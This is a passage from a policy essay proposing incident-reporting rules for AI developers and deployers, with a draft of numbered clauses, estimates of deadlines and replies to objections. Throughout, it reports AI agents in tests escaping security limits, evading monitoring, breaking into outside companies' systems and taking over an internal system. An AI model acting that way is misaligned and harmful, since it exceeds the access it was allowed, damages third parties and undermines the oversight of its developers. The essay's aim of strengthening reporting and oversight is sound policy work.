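| The alert that led to the discovery of the breach | July 19 | July 22 | None, the breach was over |

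If the rule covers only harm to outsiders, the first three rows don't apply. The last deadline then falls two days after OpenAI actually contacted Hugging Face, so the rule would have achieved nothing. If the rule covers near misses, a report would have been due by June 30, and arguably a month earlier.

A report on June 30 would have prevented the breach only if an official had read it within days, over the Independence Day weekend, understood why the agents' behavior mattered, and persuaded or ordered OpenAI to stop its cyber tests. The tests would have had to stay stopped, because the breach came from later runs. An outsider might well have agreed with OpenAI's on-call staff that the test could continue. If each of these three steps had an even chance of success, the report would have had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the breach.

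A rule can reduce this dependence on the regulator by requiring the developer to pause. If agents get past a security limit, the activity should stop until a named executive has written down why it is safe to resume. Under this rule, an executive might still have let OpenAI restart its cyber tests on July 7, but would first have had to ask what the agents had been doing and record the answer.

The most valuable report might have been one about Anthropic's January incident. A 30-day review would have found it by March 2, even if it happened on January 31. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's next incident came in April at the earliest, and Google's models broke into three companies in May, also during a test by that partner, Irregular.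 A warning in early March could have led Irregular to check its connections before any of these later incidents, provided that the same kind of fault caused them and someone had told the other clients.

### A draft rule

The following clauses combine the most promising features for AI. No study supports these exact numbers of days, so a regulator should be able to change them after seeing the first year's reports.

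For developers:

1. A developer must report any event in which an AI system gets past a limit on its access to networks, accounts or machines, or evades monitoring. This applies even if the system never leaves the developer's own network.
2. It must report any event in which a system under test or in internal use acts on an outside organization's computers, accounts or web forms without approval from that organization or a responsible employee. Reading public web pages doesn't count.
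3. It must report any event in which its system may have contributed to a death, a serious injury or major damage. It doesn't have to establish intent, cause or future risk before reporting under any of these clauses.
4. The clock starts when any employee or contractor sees evidence that reasonably suggests such an event. If the evidence was in the logs, the clock starts no later than 30 days after the event, whether or not anyone looked.
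5. Within 72 hours, the developer must send the regulator a short notice with the date of the event, the date of the first signal and whatever else it knows. It must also notify any affected organization within 72 hours of identifying it.
6. The developer must pause the activity until a named executive has recorded why it can safely resume, and must send that record to the regulator.
7. Within 30 days of the notice, it must send a fuller report, followed by monthly updates until it has fixed the cause.
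8. It must keep logs of every run in which a system could act on outside systems or cross a security limit. It must keep them for two years and review them within 30 days.
9. The regulator must publish a short account, including the main dates, within 30 days of the notice. It may withhold security details for up to 90 days, or longer if it gives written reasons.
10. A developer that meets these deadlines pays no fine for the event. One that reviewed its logs on time but missed the event also pays none if it reports within 72 hours of finding it. One that failed to review them pays a quarter of the usual fine if it comes forward before anyone else exposes the event.
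11. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, deleted logs, false reports or a known cause that the developer left unfixed. Victims can still claim damages.
12. Employees and contractors may report confidentially to an independent body that can't punish them, and the developer may not retaliate.

An outside company that tests models would have the same duties. It would also have to warn every client whose tests might share the fault.

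For deployers:

1. An organization that uses an AI agent must act if the agent enters someone else's system without permission, or may have contributed to a death, a serious injury or major damage. Within 72 hours of any employee noticing, it must tell the developer and the people affected.
2. It must send the same notice to a regulator if the harm is serious, or if it runs the model on its own computers. If a regulator already supervises the organization, the notice goes there.
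3. It must keep a record of the agent's actions for a year. A large deployer must review those records within 30 days, while a small one has to check them only after a complaint or an alert.
4. It must send a fuller report within 30 days if the regulator asks for one, and the developer must help to explain what the model did.
5. A deployer that reports on time gets the same protection from fines as a developer.

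The first two clauses for developers would cover all the incidents in the earlier test of OpenAI's proposal, including the takeover of its internal system, the murder tip and the visa applications. The 30-day limit in the fourth clause resembles aviation's "should have been aware" wording but sets a date. Under this limit, the police should have heard about the tip by August 20, and a developer couldn't postpone the deadline by leaving its logs unread.

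The questions that Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer are a good starting point for the fuller report. They include how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how hard the models were to contain, and which safeguards it had turned off. A developer can't answer most of these within 72 hours, so they belong in the second stage.

### Too many reports, and other objections

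Legislators have reason to worry about a flood of trivial reports. After the FAA became stricter about minor errors, the largest US pilots' union began advising members to report even the smallest ones, according to a columnist in Flying, who expected an overload. But NASA has handled large numbers of reports with very few people. The director of its reporting program told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, although the volume was setting records and funding had been flat since 1997.

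Under the draft, developers would report only events that someone had reason to take seriously, not every automated alarm. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, about one in 120 million. Minor breaches of internal limits would be far more common, though nobody outside the companies knows how common. The regulator could let developers report familiar kinds of breach as a monthly count, unless an agent had reached the internet or taken control of an account or machine. Without that exception, OpenAI could have added its June 27 warning to a monthly total. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting a regulator narrow the list of reportable events once it understands a type of event well enough.

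An increase in reports will sometimes be mistaken for a decline in safety. When air traffic controllers' reported errors rose by more than half in a year, newspapers treated the rise as alarming, but the magazine Flying pointed out that a new no-fault reporting policy could explain much of it. An AI regulator should therefore publish the number of runs each developer reviewed alongside the number of incidents the developer found.

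A developer might respond to the rule by looking less carefully for failures. The 30-day limit and the reduced fines remove much of the reason to avoid a search, but a company could still run a poor one and claim that it had honestly missed an event. Inspectors could test this claim by hiding, say, 20 staged incidents in the logs and counting how many the review finds. The claim is believable if the review finds 19 of them, but finding only four would show that the developer hardly searched.

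The risk of revealing security-sensitive details is a stronger objection to publishing incidents than to reporting them to the government. A description of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, and a government database of such descriptions would attract hackers. The 72-hour notice therefore shouldn't include working attack code or the names of unrepaired flaws. The company that makes the faulty software needs those details immediately, and OpenAI warned one such company the day after finding a flaw. The public can learn that an incident happened without waiting for the repair, and get those details once the repair is ready.

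The burden on small deployers would usually be light. If a ten-person travel agency found that its booking agent had logged in to a stranger's account, it would have to email the developer and the account's owner, and keep a record that the software could store automatically. It wouldn't need a compliance department. If the rule used existing regulators, many larger companies wouldn't have to deal with a new agency. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly thought that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal. They also recommended making thresholds easy to revise, which would help here because a company's headcount is a poor guide to how many agents it runs.

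Small companies that run open models on their own computers would have the heaviest duties for their size, because no developer has their logs and they would have to report to a regulator themselves. Exempting them would save some paperwork, but then no one would report their incidents unless a victim noticed.
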